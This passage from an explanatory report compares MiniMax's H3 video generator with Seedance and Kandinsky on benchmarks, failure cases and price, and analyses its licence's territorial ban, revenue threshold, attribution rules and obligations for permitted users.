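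H3's clearest win over Seedance 2.5 was on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. In its image-to-video ranking of 23 October, H3 came first among Chinese models with 71.46 points out of 100. Wan 3.0 scored 66.63 and Seedance 2.5 scored 64.63, the technology site 快科技 reported in *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, included only for reference, scored 67.38.

The total score is the average of two parts, basic abilities and practical applications. Wan 3.0 beat H3 on basic abilities, 68.51 to 67.10, but H3 came first overall because it led on practical applications, 75.82 to 64.75. This fits the impression that MiniMax built H3 for commercial jobs.

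SuperCLUE also counted a task as zero if a model refused it or could not run it. Seedance 2.5 lost points this way because it restricts the showing of real people, limits clip length and moderates content. If zeros made up just under a tenth of its results, its average on the remaining tasks would equal H3's total. The ranking therefore depends on how permissive a model is as well as how capable it is. A refusal is a failure for a customer with a job to finish, but it is little guide to picture quality.

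### Side by side with Kandinsky

Kandinsky Lab, a rival developer, has published a more detailed comparison. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) introduces an open-weight model with 29 billion parameters, close to H3's 33 billion, and tests it against six others, including H3 and Seedance 2.0. Annotators saw two unlabelled clips made from the same prompt, in random left-right order. They answered questions about the picture with the sound off, then turned it on to judge speech, synchronisation and other qualities. The lab collected about 200 or more comparisons for each question and took the majority view.

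H3 won on most questions, whether the models started from text or from a picture. Its lead was statistically significant on overall visual quality, visual faults, realistic movement, how well the picture and sound followed the prompt, audio quality, and how well the clip as a whole did the user's job. With 200 comparisons and no ties, a model needs roughly 57% of the votes for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so these wins were not very narrow. The lab was testing its own product, which makes its finding that H3 is "the stronger model" easier to believe.

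H3 did not win on every measure. When working from text, the models were nearly even on camera movement, although many prompts may not have asked for any. Many comparisons of speech quality and of how well the models kept sound and picture in sync ended in ties.

Seedance 2.0 also beat Kandinsky on the picture by significant margins, but annotators clearly preferred Kandinsky's speech. H3 was at least level with Kandinsky on speech, so its voices may be better than Seedance 2.0's, though the paper doesn't compare the two directly.

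Kandinsky Lab released its model under the MIT licence, a permissive licence with no territorial limits, so a company in Berlin or Seoul can use it without asking for permission. However, the model's clips last at most five seconds, and it performs worse than H3 on most measures.

### Where H3 fails at physical reasoning

Blind votes favour clips that look good, but those clips can show the wrong event. Zhao and colleagues, who reported the overall result of 41.97% given earlier, designed their test to catch such clips. Three experts judged each clip only on whether it met the requirement implied by the inputs, however good it looked.

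| Task | Cases | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a video in a sensible way | 100 | 56.00% |
| Combine a video with a sound or spoken instruction | 71 | 47.89% |
| Combine several views of one scene | 200 | 43.50% |
| Use a sound to settle what a picture shows | 146 | 27.40% |

Many of the cases with several views came from cameras on the wrists of robot grippers. H3 received the first and last frames from the left and right cameras and had to generate both views side by side, showing, for example, the grippers unscrewing a bottle cap and pouring. This is hard because the bottle's position must be consistent across the two views at every moment. H3 succeeded in 58.3% of the pouring cases but in only about a third of those involving cleaning, hinged parts or carrying objects.

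When continuing videos, H3 got all nine traffic scenes right. As an example of the reasoning involved, the researchers describe a ball rolling into the road, where a careful driver stops in case a child follows. H3 solved one of six puzzles and continued one of five cartoons correctly. These groups are too small to support much of a conclusion. There were more cases showing H3's weakness with sound. It matched machinery noises to the right event in 6 of 34 cases and the sounds of objects touching in 7 of 32, compared with 12 of 22 for sounds from nature.

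The failures followed a few patterns. H3 sometimes generated a plausible event but assigned it to the wrong thing, as when it confused a cat with a dog. Sometimes it showed the right objects but left out the action, such as typing or opening a can. In other clips, a skateboarder or a Rubik's Cube moved in physically impossible ways, or an object changed state from one moment to the next for no reason.

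From this study, the researchers can't tell whether H3 interpreted its inputs wrongly or interpreted them correctly and then rendered the event badly. To find out, they suggest removing one input at a time or swapping the sound while keeping the picture. They tested only H3, so their results are no reason to choose Seedance over it. A success rate below half is still a serious warning for a company that wants to use H3 to produce training material for robots, but it matters less to an advertiser who throws away bad takes.

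### Which Seedance came out alongside H3

Seedance 2.0 was already months old when H3 launched, so accounts that have ByteDance releasing "Seedance 2" within hours of the launch have the wrong version. VideoGen's *best ai video models* dates Seedance 2.0 to February 2026, and Artificial Analysis lists it under March. In the spring, DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported it in first and second place on two leaderboards.

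The new model was Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance released "the same day", according to a Decoder article about MiniMax putting H3's weights online. That probably means 3 August, three days after H3 went on sale, but it could also mean 31 July. The article gives no date or time for ByteDance's release, and nothing supports the claim that the releases were "hours apart". A long comparison that 雷峰网 published on the evening of 31 July mentions only Seedance 2.0, which is weak evidence for the later date.

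Claims that H3 had matched or beaten Seedance in early August referred to a version older than Seedance 2.5. Artificial Analysis's image-to-video table had no entry for Seedance 2.5 on 24 August. When it appeared there in the autumn, it was level with H3.

### Openness, length and price

Seedance 2.0 is much more closed than H3. ByteDance has not disclosed its architecture, number of parameters, training data or methods, according to DeepLearning.AI. Customers reach it through ByteDance's apps, its API or resellers. In the video editor CapCut, ByteDance blocks input pictures that contain real faces or copyrighted characters and puts an invisible watermark on the output. Anyone who lives where H3's licence permits its use can download the model, study its structure and train it further.

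H3 and Seedance 2.0 accept the same kinds and numbers of reference files. Seedance 2.5 can generate up to 30 seconds of video at once, twice H3's limit of 15. An H3 scene longer than that needs at least one join, where a face or a room can change slightly. VideoGen also lists the lack of 4K and 60 frames per second among H3's limits.

雷峰网 reported that H3 cost a third as much as Seedance 2.0, and put "70% cheaper" in its headline. The published dollar prices show a smaller difference:

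| Service | Per second | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| H3 at 2K, August | $0.13 | $1.95 |
| H3 at 768 pixels, November | $0.08 | $1.20 |
| Seedance 2.0 at 720 pixels, August | $0.15 | $2.27 |
| Seedance 2.0 at 720 pixels through the reseller Higgsfield, spring | $0.30 | $4.50 |

The first three rows are calculated from Artificial Analysis's prices per minute, and the Higgsfield price comes from DeepLearning.AI's article. At 2K, H3 was only 14% cheaper than Seedance 2.0, but its frames had four times as many pixels. At similar resolutions, H3's November price was 47% below Seedance 2.0's August price. baiweiff's page estimates Seedance 2.0 at $0.25 to $0.30 a second for 1080p, which would also make H3's 2K output about half the price. Half is therefore a safer estimate of the saving than 雷峰网's 70%, although that figure may refer to prices in mainland China.

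Customers in the excluded countries can get the lower price too, but the licence bars them from running H3 on their own hardware, which would avoid the per-clip charge. This restriction matters most to studios that make thousands of clips.

### What reviewers preferred

雷峰网 described only one direct test of the two models, using a prompt about two magicians. They wave their wands, smoke rises, and when it clears their suits have swapped colours but their gloves have not. Then they bow and the curtain behind them closes, fading from dark red to dark blue. 雷峰网 judged that H3 got this right very often and that Seedance 2.0 was slightly worse, but did not say how many times it ran the prompt. The prompt mainly tests whether a model can keep track of several instructions at once, so it suited H3, which is built around long written descriptions.

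In its wider review, 雷峰网 praised H3 for titles, packaging and effects, which editors add after filming. It praised Seedance for consistency between shots and convincing movement, and noted that some creators already used Seedance in place of cheap test shoots. The milk-tea advertisement is consistent with this assessment, because its repeated handover was a fault in joining one shot to the next.

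baiweiff's page traces H3's advantage over Seedance 2.0 mainly to editing, where H3 follows written instructions and Seedance works from reference material. VideoGen recommended Seedance 2.0 for output that has to match existing material, and H3 for high resolution at a low price. VideoGen has since built its own product on H3, so it is no longer a neutral judge. A studio choosing between them would do well to try H3 first for a product video full of captions, and Seedance for a dramatic scene with several cuts.

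## What the territorial ban forbids

The H3 licence bans use by location, regardless of the user's nationality. An American may run the downloaded model in Tokyo but not in New York. The ban also covers videos made with the model, so a studio that lawfully generates a video in Singapore breaks the licence if it shows the video in Berlin. MiniMax would have difficulty enforcing the ban against a client or viewer who never accepted the terms.

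No court appears to have interpreted the licence, so any account of its scope rests on its wording and general principles of contract and copyright law.

### The wording

*MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License*, an Atlas Cloud guide dated 5 August 2026, quotes the main clauses with their section numbers. Atlas Cloud sells hosted access to H3 and gains when customers don't run the weights themselves, so its advice warrants more caution than its quotations.

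Section I.5 names the Excluded Territories, described in Atlas Cloud's headline as "4 Countries": the US, the EU, the UK and South Korea. The EU has 27 members, so the ban covers 30 countries. The definition uses political units, so the ban follows their legal borders. French Guiana is in South America but is part of the EU, and Jersey is not part of the EU or the UK. If another country joins the EU, a court might have to decide whether the ban automatically extends to it.

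Section I.6 defines the model as the video generator "together with its software and algorithms, including trained model weights", as MiniMax released them on Hugging Face. The licence calls this material the MiniMax H3 Works.

Under section V.4, a licensee may not "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" the Works "or any of their Outputs or results" outside the Applicable Territory. Downloading the weights reproduces them, and fine-tuning modifies them. "Display" matters mostly for clips. "Use" is the broadest verb and the hardest to tie to a location. The list doesn't include possession, so a Canadian who downloads H3 in Toronto and takes her laptop to Buffalo arguably doesn't breach the ban until she runs the model or plays a clip there.

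The licence grants no permission in the Excluded Territories. Under section V.4, licensees elsewhere, such as a studio in Singapore, also promise not to do certain things in those territories. MiniMax's control over where clips go depends on this promise, because it can withhold permission to copy its own weights but "claims no rights over the Outputs you generate" (section VI.4).

Exhibit A, the licence's list of prohibited uses, repeats the ban as its first item. Section V.2 requires anyone who offers H3 to others to bind those users to the protections in section V and Exhibit A, so a video service in Singapore that runs the weights must pass the ban on to its customers. Tencent (2025) had already put a similar territorial limit in its licence for the image generator HunyuanImage 3.0.

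### Identical clips under different terms

The ban does not apply to clips from MiniMax's hosted API. As Atlas Cloud points out, a customer who has never downloaded a checkpoint has never accepted the Community License. Such customers are covered by MiniMax's platform terms, which include provisions for those who choose the United States as their service region.

Two clips that look the same can therefore have a different status in Berlin, depending on who ran the model. Atlas Cloud suggests keeping a one-line record of each delivery with the time, model, price and terms that applied. This is sensible, because a studio that makes some clips locally and others through the API may otherwise be unable to show later which is which.

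Atlas Cloud's distinction between hosted and local use is too simple for some services, though. If a company forwards its customers' requests to MiniMax, the weights licence is irrelevant to those customers. If it runs downloaded weights on its own servers, it needs permission to do so and must pass on the territorial ban, unless MiniMax has agreed otherwise. A customer in London therefore needs to know which the company does.

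In the H3 model card, MiniMax also recommends a workflow that combines the downloadable weights with the hosted service, running H3-Base locally between the hosted stages. The finished video could well count as an Output of the weights, because the local stage produces an Output and the words "or results" in section V.4 may include a sharper version of it. A studio that wants to show the video in an excluded country would be safer using the API for all three stages.

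Passing MiniMax's content filter would not help, since the model card makes clear that the filter does not alter a licensee's obligations.

The ban does not cover the encoder, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, which is a large part of the download. According to the H3 licence, the encoder is separately licensed under Apache 2.0, which has no territorial limit. Someone in Frankfurt can run the encoder alone, but needs MiniMax's permission to run the generator.

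### A server in Frankfurt

A company in Singapore that rents a graphics processor in Frankfurt to run H3 for customers in Asia has to copy the weights onto a machine in Germany and use them there. Section V.4 forbids both, wherever the company and its customers are. Atlas Cloud reaches the same conclusion about clips rendered on a Frankfurt machine, and the wording is hard to read any other way.

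A studio could break the licence this way by accident, because some cloud services automatically choose a data centre by price or spare capacity. The studio would have to restrict its jobs to permitted regions.

The reverse case, in which an engineer in Frankfurt runs the model on a server in Singapore and the weights never leave Singapore, is less clear. She could argue that the "use" takes place in Singapore, where the model runs, while MiniMax could answer that it takes place in Germany, where she is. The dispute would rarely matter, because the ban also covers Outputs, and she would display one in Germany when she played the finished clip on her screen.

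### An advertisement in Berlin

In the next case, a Singapore studio lawfully generates an advertisement on its own hardware and sends it to a broadcaster in Berlin. The studio distributes an Output in Germany by sending it, and the broadcaster displays one by airing it. Atlas Cloud calls the advertisement "unauthorized", which is right as far as the studio's own promise goes. The clause applies to "any" Output, so it would also cover a three-second H3 shot in a one-minute advertisement.

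The wording does not specify how much editing turns an Output into something else. A colour-corrected clip is surely still an Output. If an animator used an H3 clip as a rough draft and redrew every frame by hand, the audience would see the animator's drawings, but MiniMax could argue that those drawings are "results" of the model.

It is also unclear what happens if the Berlin client collects the file in Singapore and takes it home, because the studio has then delivered the clip inside the Applicable Territory and someone else displays it outside. If the contract was for a German campaign, the studio could hardly deny having a part in the display. But if the client had ordered an advertisement for Singapore and later reused it in Germany without asking, the studio would have a good defence.

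A studio that notices the problem in time can remake a 15-second advertisement through the API for about two dollars. The new clip would not match the old one exactly, so remaking a single product shot is easier than remaking a film with many connected scenes.

Showing versions made with the weights in the EU or the US would breach the licence agreement with MiniMax, but no German or American statute makes a clip unlawful merely because H3's licence excludes the country. Atlas Cloud therefore overstates the ban when it writes that such versions "could not legally run in the EU or the US at all".

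### An American in Tokyo

A US citizen who lives in Tokyo and runs H3 on a computer there is using the model in the Applicable Territory. Neither section V.4 nor the definition of the Excluded Territories depends on citizenship.

Residence is almost as clear. A New Yorker who spends a week in Tokyo and runs H3 only there also complies with section V.4. The only reason for doubt is that MiniMax's *Q&A About License* invites "US-based persons" and "persons based in these regions" to apply for formal licences, and someone on a week's holiday is still based in New York. But these phrases describe who may apply and do not replace the territorial test in the licence. They do confirm that MiniMax had location in mind rather than nationality.

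In its licence for the language model M2.5, dated February 2026, MiniMax (2026) defined "you" to include an employer on whose behalf someone accepts the agreement. If the H3 licence works the same way, a California company may be the licensee when an employee in its Tokyo office accepts the terms. The Tokyo office could still run the model, because section V.4 restricts acts based on where they happen. But it could not send the clips to its US headquarters for approval, since that would distribute Outputs in the US. For a multinational company, this limit on sharing clips may be a bigger obstacle than the ban on running the weights.

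### Research samples from Seoul

Whether a Korean student needs a separate licence from MiniMax depends on where she works. She needs one if she runs the weights at a university in Seoul, even if she earns nothing from the work. The quoted territorial wording contains no exception for research.

A student in Toronto can run the model freely, but publishing its output may break the licence. A project page with sample clips can be viewed in Seoul, Paris and Chicago, and "display", taken literally, could include making a clip available to viewers there. On that reading, every public upload from a permitted country such as Brazil would also break the licence, and permitted users could share their work only in private or on sites that block visitors from the 30 barred countries.

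Section III.3 of the licence makes that reading hard to accept, because it encourages licensees to write a technical blog post about H3. People normally publish such posts worldwide and illustrate them with samples, and MiniMax is unlikely to encourage something that breaks its own terms. A court could therefore read "display" as covering only clips aimed at an audience in an excluded country, such as a Korean-language advertisement, rather than every page that someone there can open. This seems the better reading, but the student would be relying on an interpretation that MiniMax has not endorsed.

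Below MiniMax's answers on Hugging Face, a commenter asked whether users in excluded territories needed a formal licence "just to post research outputs". MiniMax answered only the commenter's other question, about the application form.

The word "results" could cause further trouble for researchers. If it includes measurements, MiniMax could also object to a table of H3's test scores in a paper. The phrase "Outputs or results" better fits a narrower reading that covers only generated video and sound, since scores come from the people who judge the clips.

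### A Brazilian model downloaded in London

A developer in Brazil may fine-tune H3, and under section VI.1 she owns her Model Derivatives, the modified versions she creates. But she cannot grant others any rights to MiniMax's weights that she does not hold herself. Someone who downloads her model in London copies MiniMax's material in the UK, where the licence gives him no rights.

Putting a more generous licence on the modified model would not change this. *MiniMax-H3-minirun*, nanguoyu's note on his repackaged copy of H3, lists two community add-ons released under Apache 2.0. One is a LoRA, a small file of adjustments loaded on top of a model, which makes H3 work in four steps. The other is a compact video decoder. He treats both as derivatives of H3 and concludes that the two licences apply "together, not in the alternative". The Londoner would therefore still lack MiniMax's permission,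 even with the add-on author's.

This conclusion is sound for a complete fine-tuned model. It is less certain for a LoRA on its own, which contains its author's adjustments and need not include any of MiniMax's original weights. Whether downloading one in London breaks the licence depends on how broadly "derivative" is read. But the LoRA does nothing until the user loads it onto H3, and he would need MiniMax's permission for H3 itself.

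The Brazilian developer may also be in breach, because she has distributed a version of H3 to someone in London. Section V.4 forbids the distribution itself, whether or not she warned the recipient. Section III.1 requires her to give the licence to everyone who receives the model, and stating the territorial limit prominently as well would show good faith. Blocking downloads from the excluded countries would be a stronger precaution.

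Soon after the release, Shinku asked how H3 could be on Hugging Face, since Hugging Face is an American company. MiniMax can upload the model because the owner of a work does not need a licence from itself. That explanation does not cover people who upload modified copies, if the files end up on American servers. MiniMax could not easily treat hundreds of public derivatives as violations while promoting H3 as a model for others to build on. A developer could argue that MiniMax had accepted the practice, although silence alone is seldom enough to change a contract.

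### What MiniMax could claim

Under section IX, the licensor is Nanonoble Pte. Ltd., and the Hong Kong courts hear disputes under Hong Kong law. "Pte. Ltd." is the usual ending for a private company's name in Singapore. MiniMax chose Singapore law for the M2.5 licence in February.

Nanonoble could bring a contract claim against someone who accepted the licence and then broke it. It would have to prove the agreement, the breach and the loss. For the Berlin advertisement, the loss might be only what the studio would have paid for the clip through the API, or what MiniMax would have charged for permission. An order to stop showing the advertisement would hurt the studio far more, especially in the middle of a campaign.

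The studio could also lose its right to use H3 in Singapore. MiniMax's M2.5 licence ends if the user breaches it, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Even without such a clause, Hong Kong's common law generally lets one party end a contract if the other commits a serious enough breach. A year of deliberate sales into Germany might be serious enough, though a single mistaken upload probably would not be.

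The Londoner in the earlier example might reply that he never accepted any contract. That would help him against a contract claim but leave him without permission to copy the weights. MiniMax would then turn to copyright, which an owner can enforce against people who have no agreement with it.

A copyright claim could also fail, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. A training program sets these numbers, and no person writes them. Hong Kong's copyright statute protects some works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats whoever arranged for the work to be created as its author. US courts have required a human author. MiniMax could point to the choices its engineers made in designing and training H3, but those choices are distinct from the billions of numbers in the file.

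Hong Kong law governs the contract, but copyright is national, so the choice of Hong Kong law would not decide this question everywhere. If someone copied the weights in Frankfurt, a court, even one outside Germany, would normally apply German copyright law to decide whether the copying infringed MiniMax's rights. Nanonoble would also have to show that it holds those rights. The notice that must accompany every copy, which nanguoyu reproduces, lists the copyright owner only as "MiniMax".

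If MiniMax won in Hong Kong against a defendant with money only in Germany or the US, it would have to ask a court in that country to recognise the judgment. The cost makes a case against a hobbyist unlikely. A company with a public product and substantial revenue would be a more realistic target.

### Clients and viewers who never accepted the licence

The studio's promise in section V.4 does not automatically bind its client in Berlin. Hong Kong follows the common-law rule that a contract cannot impose duties on someone who is not a party to it. A Hong Kong ordinance in force since 2016 lets outsiders enforce some contract terms made for their benefit, but it does not change that rule.

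If MiniMax owned copyright in the clips, it could get around this problem by objecting to anyone who copied or broadcast them without permission. But MiniMax says it claims no rights over Outputs, which makes this very difficult. Someone who watches the advertisement in Berlin or shares it with a friend therefore has little to fear from the territorial clause.

The client faces somewhat more legal risk than the viewer. It may have agreed to the restriction in its own contract with the studio, which the studio could then enforce. MiniMax might also accuse the client of inducing the studio to break the licence. This is a civil wrong in common-law countries, but MiniMax would have to show that the client knew of the licence and meant to bring about the breach. That would be hard to prove against a client that ordered a finished advertisement without asking how the studio made it, and easier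 against one that had read section V.4 and told the studio to ignore it.

The clause can still keep clips out of Berlin without binding anyone there. Clients often require a studio to guarantee that it has the right to supply its work for the intended market. A studio that made the advertisement with the downloaded weights cannot honestly give that guarantee for Germany unless MiniMax has granted separate permission. If it gives the guarantee anyway and problems follow, the client can claim against the studio, whether or not MiniMax is involved.

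The Outputs clause is therefore strongest against professional licensees and very weak against the public. It gives a careful agency good reason to use the API for work in the excluded countries, but MiniMax has no comparable way to remove a popular clip once strangers have shared it.

### Changes since August

There is no sign that MiniMax had changed the territorial clauses by early December, and it has promised to announce any change. Its licensing arrangements with the Nvidia-linked team are consistent with the US exclusion still being in force in early November, but they are weak evidence because the licence's revenue threshold would require a company of Nvidia's size to get separate authorisation in any country.

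The way to get separate permission did change. Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI, offers commercial licences for running H3 locally and describes them as "available globally" in *MiniMax commercial licensing*, last updated on 1 September. These are individual agreements and do not change the Community License.

If MiniMax shortens the list of Excluded Territories, the new licence will not necessarily excuse what people did under the old one. MiniMax also could not add Japan to the list and expect people there who had already downloaded H3 to stop using it, unless the version they accepted reserved that power. Users therefore have a reason to keep the licence that came with their copy. nanguoyu stored the full text with his files and noted the exact revision of MiniMax's repository it came from.

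## What the licence asks of permitted users

In Brazil, Japan and the rest of the Applicable Territory, most people can run H3, fine-tune it and sell the resulting clips without paying MiniMax or asking its permission. Companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need written authorisation. All users accept limits on what they do with the model and its clips, and they carry the legal risk if a clip infringes someone's rights.

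The clauses below are given as Atlas Cloud quoted or summarised them on 5 August. In a guide to running H3 locally, MiniMax (2026) describes the licence as of 26 August and lists terms on the same subjects: territory, commercial use, distribution, attribution, safeguards and acceptable use.

### The $20 million threshold

Section IV.1 requires "a separate, prior written authorization from MiniMax" once the licensee's commercial products and services bring in more than $20 million a year. The figure refers to the licensee's own sales, so a start-up that has raised $50 million but sold almost nothing is below the threshold, as is a small agency with a very rich client. PipeNetwork's *MiniMax-H3-MLX-8bit*, the documentation for a version of H3 converted to run on Apple computers, also ties the threshold to revenue from commercial products.

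The licence is less clear on whether products that don't use H3 count. Suppose a Japanese broadcaster that earns $500 million a year wants to use H3 for a single title sequence. It needs authorisation before it starts if all its products count, but may never need any if only those made with H3 do. The broader reading seems more natural, and a company near the threshold would be wise to assume it.

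A company above the threshold applies by email, with a set subject line. Atlas Cloud's account of the clause includes no price, deadline or grounds for refusal, so a large company has no right to approval.

The automatic permission that comes with the download covers commercial use only by companies making under $20 million. A bigger company can use H3 commercially once MiniMax authorises it. The Decoder reported that commercial use is "only permitted" for companies making under $20 million, which leaves out this second route.

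A small business in Brazil doesn't need to buy a licence merely because it charges for clips it makes with H3. Comfy wrongly suggested otherwise in August, when it announced that it would sell commercial licences for H3 and wrote that anyone who runs the model locally for business needs one, whatever their size. That would make the threshold in section IV.1 pointless. In the note on his repackaged copy, nanguoyu describes the authorisation requirement as one for "large commercial users". Comfy itself says on its help page that MiniMax's music model is free for commercial use below the same $20 million threshold.

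### Displaying the name

Section IV.2 requires the name "MiniMax H3" to appear prominently on "the user interface of commercial product or service that uses MiniMax H3". An app in which customers type prompts clearly has such an interface, but a finished advertisement doesn't. Atlas Cloud concludes that the credit belongs in the app or on the website, not in the client's film. This is the better reading, although Atlas Cloud confuses the point by illustrating its article with a product shot that has "Powered by MiniMax H3" in one corner and an "AI-GENERATED" badge in the other.

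Both labels are optional, though Section III.3 encourages them, along with the technical blog post mentioned earlier. Local law may still require a label on AI-generated video.

### Passing the terms on

Users who share the model have further duties. Section III.1 requires them to give a copy of the licence to everyone who receives the model or uses a related product, and section III.4 prescribes a one-line copyright notice. Anyone who changes the files must also mark them as modified. MrMofer's page for another Apple version, *MiniMax-H3 MLX*, does this near the top and adds the optional "Powered by" line.

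These duties also apply to anyone who gets the model from another user rather than from MiniMax. PipeNetwork compressed MiniMax's generator to 8-bit precision and published the result with the licence attached. nanguoyu then repackaged PipeNetwork's files for a program of his own and included a verbatim copy of the licence, the notice and a separate list of changes. Someone who downloads his version in Osaka has the same obligations as someone who downloaded the original. PipeNetwork released its own conversion code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which it could do because it wrote that code.

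A company that lets others use H3 must pass on the territorial ban and the other limits in section V and Exhibit A. In practice it has to add these limits to its terms of service, because customers who never see MiniMax's licence will not otherwise have agreed to them.

### No training of other models

Section V.3 forbids using H3 or its Outputs to improve any other AI model. Fine-tuning H3 is allowed, since the result is a version of H3. The four-step and eight-step versions should be allowed for the same reason. But a developer may not, for example, train LTX-2.5 on clips generated with H3.

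MiniMax presumably wants to stop rivals from copying H3's abilities cheaply, but the clause also affects many users who are not rivals. A robotics company would violate it by training its robots' control model on H3 footage. So would a university group that trains a detector of AI-generated video on H3 clips, even though a better detector would help limit the misuse that MiniMax says it worries about. Testing is harder to judge. A laboratory that compares its own model with H3 and publishes the scores has not trained its model on H3's output, but if it then uses H3's clips to decide what to fix, MiniMax could argue that the clips helped improve the laboratory's model.

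Like the territorial limit on clips, the ban is weak because it is only a promise by the licensee. Someone who collects H3 videos from public websites and trains on them may never have accepted the licence.

### Safeguards against abuse

Under section V.5, users must build safeguards against abuse, test them and review them periodically. They must also provide a channel for reporting misuse and suspend people who repeatedly break the rules. These duties make most sense for a service where strangers generate clips, since an animator working alone has no other users to suspend. MiniMax calls them a "hosted-service safeguard" term in its guide.

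MiniMax's guide runs H3 with SGLang, a free program that lets other software send requests to a model. The guide's example accepts requests only from the same computer. Before opening the service to the internet, the operator should make users identify themselves, limit their requests, log activity and add the abuse controls the licence requires. MiniMax warns that SGLang doesn't provide these safeguards.

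The developer who asked about hosting an uncensored version of H3 promised "filters for legality". Filters would meet only part of section V.5, which also requires a reporting channel and a way to suspend users. He would also have to ensure that his users comply with Exhibit A.

For a two-person start-up, this could well be a heavier burden than the graphics cards. Atlas Cloud thinks so, though it sells the hosted alternative. The clauses it describes set no standard for the safeguards, such as a maximum failure rate, so the start-up would have to guess how much is enough.

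### Who owns the results and who pays

Users own their fine-tuned versions of the model, and MiniMax claims no rights in Outputs. A user may still have no rights in a generated clip, because copyright protection depends on the country and on how much a person contributed to the clip.

Section VI.4 makes users "entirely responsible for the Outputs and any subsequent use thereof". Section VI.3 also requires them to defend and indemnify MiniMax against third-party claims arising from their use. If a photographer sued both a studio and MiniMax over a clip the studio had made, the studio would have to pay for its own defence and MiniMax's, and for any damages against either. MiniMax supplies the model "as is" and gives no warranty of title or non-infringement, so it doesn't promise that it holds all the rights in the model.

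Careful prompts don't remove this risk. In one of MiniMax's demonstration clips, which Atlas Cloud reproduces, the prompt named a sportswear website as a style reference and came with a photograph of a shoe. It didn't ask for a logo, but H3 drew a legible Nike swoosh and the name of a product line. A permitted user who sold that clip would bear the trademark risk alone.

MiniMax promises to defend customers of its hosted API if someone claims that their use of the service infringes a patent or copyright, and to pay the resulting judgment or settlement up to a cap. To qualify, customers must have paid their fees and kept to the agreed use, and they must report the claim promptly, give MiniMax sole control of the defence and help with it. The promise does not cover trademarks, a person's likeness or claims that arise from the customer's own material, so it would not have covered the swoosh.

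The API's terms let MiniMax use customers' input and generated clips to "develop, and improve" its services, a drawback that may matter more to an advertising agency. An agency with photographs of an unannounced product might prefer to run the weights on its own machines and accept the liability.

### A studio in São Paulo

Suppose that a twelve-person studio in São Paulo fine-tunes H3 on its own footage and sells clips to clients. Its duties arise in roughly this order:

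1. **Downloading the weights.** The studio accepts the licence and keeps a copy. With sales of perhaps $2 million a year, it needs no authorisation and pays no fee.
2. **Fine-tuning.** It needs the rights to its training footage. MiniMax's guide points to a training recipe tested on eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. A small studio would probably rent such chips, and they must be outside the Excluded Territories. The studio owns the fine-tuned version, but may not use H3's clips to train a different model.
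3. **Making clips.** Someone checks each clip for stray logos, recognisable faces and anything else that Exhibit A prohibits.
4. **Selling clips.** Outputs are not modified models under the licence, so a client who receives only a video doesn't need the list of changes. The studio should still write two limits into the contract: no showing in the Excluded Territories and no training of other AI models. If it sells H3 video through an online ordering page, "MiniMax H3" should appear there.
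5. **Letting clients make their own clips.** If the studio opens a web page where clients enter prompts, it must display the name in the interface, bind the clients to MiniMax's restrictions, and set up the safeguards, reporting channel and suspensions.
6. **Handing over the model.** A client who wants the fine-tuned files must receive the licence and the copyright notice, and the studio must mark what it changed.
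7. **Answering a complaint.** If a rights holder objects to a clip, the studio pays for its own defence and possibly for MiniMax's.
8. **Growing.** Before its yearly sales pass $20 million, the studio applies for written authorisation.

If a client then asks to show one of the clips in New York, the studio must refuse, get MiniMax's permission or make the clip another way, because it has promised not to distribute or display Outputs there.

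Remaking the clip through the API is harder than it was for the Berlin advertisement, because the hosted H3 doesn't contain the studio's fine-tuning. The studio could upload reference pictures to recover some of the style, but they should come from its original footage, because if it used frames from the old clip, the new one might count as a "result" of the downloaded weights. If the client applies to MiniMax for a licence instead, the studio should make sure that it is covered too, since it made the promise.

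### Is it open?

The Open Source Initiative's definition has ten points. H3's licence fails at least four of them:

| Open Source Definition | H3's licence |
|---|---|
| 1. Anyone may redistribute | Fails: not in the Excluded Territories |
| 2. Source code is available | Doubtful: includes weights and code to run them, but not the training data |
| 3. Modified versions are allowed | Partly meets: allowed, with the same territorial limits |
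| 4. Any protection of the author's original still allows modified versions | Meets: users only have to mark their changes |
| 5. No discrimination against persons or groups | Fails: excludes 30 countries and treats large companies differently |
| 6. No discrimination against fields of endeavour | Fails: bans improving other AI models, among other uses |
| 7. Recipients need no further licence | Fails: people in excluded countries and large companies do |
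| 8. Rights don't depend on one product | Meets: repackaged copies carry the same terms |
| 9. No restrictions on other software distributed with it | Probably meets: the encoder keeps its Apache licence |
| 10. No dependence on a technology or style of interface | Doubtful: assumes that a commercial product has a user interface |

The attribution requirement alone would not stop H3 from qualifying as open source, since the Open Source Initiative approved a licence in 2007 that requires a credit on the program's screen. The territorial ban does disqualify it, even if MiniMax's legal worries are genuine, because the Initiative's commentary on the fifth point of its definition lets a licence warn users about export laws but not incorporate those restrictions. The Initiative's separate definition for AI, published in 2024, also requires detailed information about the training data, which MiniMax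 has not provided.

The release can still reasonably be called open in a looser sense. Almost nine in ten people worldwide live in the Applicable Territory. They can sell the clips they make and, unlike Seedance's customers, study the weights, change them and run them offline. The São Paulo studio can do nearly all its work without contacting MiniMax, and MiniMax could not switch off the studio's copy. MiniMax also argues that the alternative was to hold the weights back everywhere until regulation became clearer, which could have taken years.

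In *Machine Learning Research*, DeepLearning.AI called H3 "Only Minimally Open". A developer commenting below MiniMax's answers about the licence objected that public weights are not meaningfully open if many of the people MiniMax advertised them to can't legally use them. The restrictions also affect people in permitted countries, who can't train other models with H3 or freely show their clips abroad. MiniMax's open release also left out the "undistilled" weights that developers wanted for fine-tuning, and Comfy now offers them to customers on its Enterprise plan.

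H3 can fairly be described as "open weights" if the description mentions the territorial limit, but not as "open source". PipeNetwork tells its users that the licence "is not an open-source licence."

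## The Hollywood lawsuit and the exclusion of the United States

MiniMax explains the four exclusions in the question-and-answer page it posted alongside the weights, though its account changes slightly between posts. In the opening answers, it attributes the exclusions to rules on AI video that are changing faster than those on text or code. For the US, it adds that it is involved in copyright proceedings over generative video. In a follow-up post, it says the US exclusion "stems from" litigation with major Hollywood studios and attributes the other three to unsettled regulation of AI-generated video.

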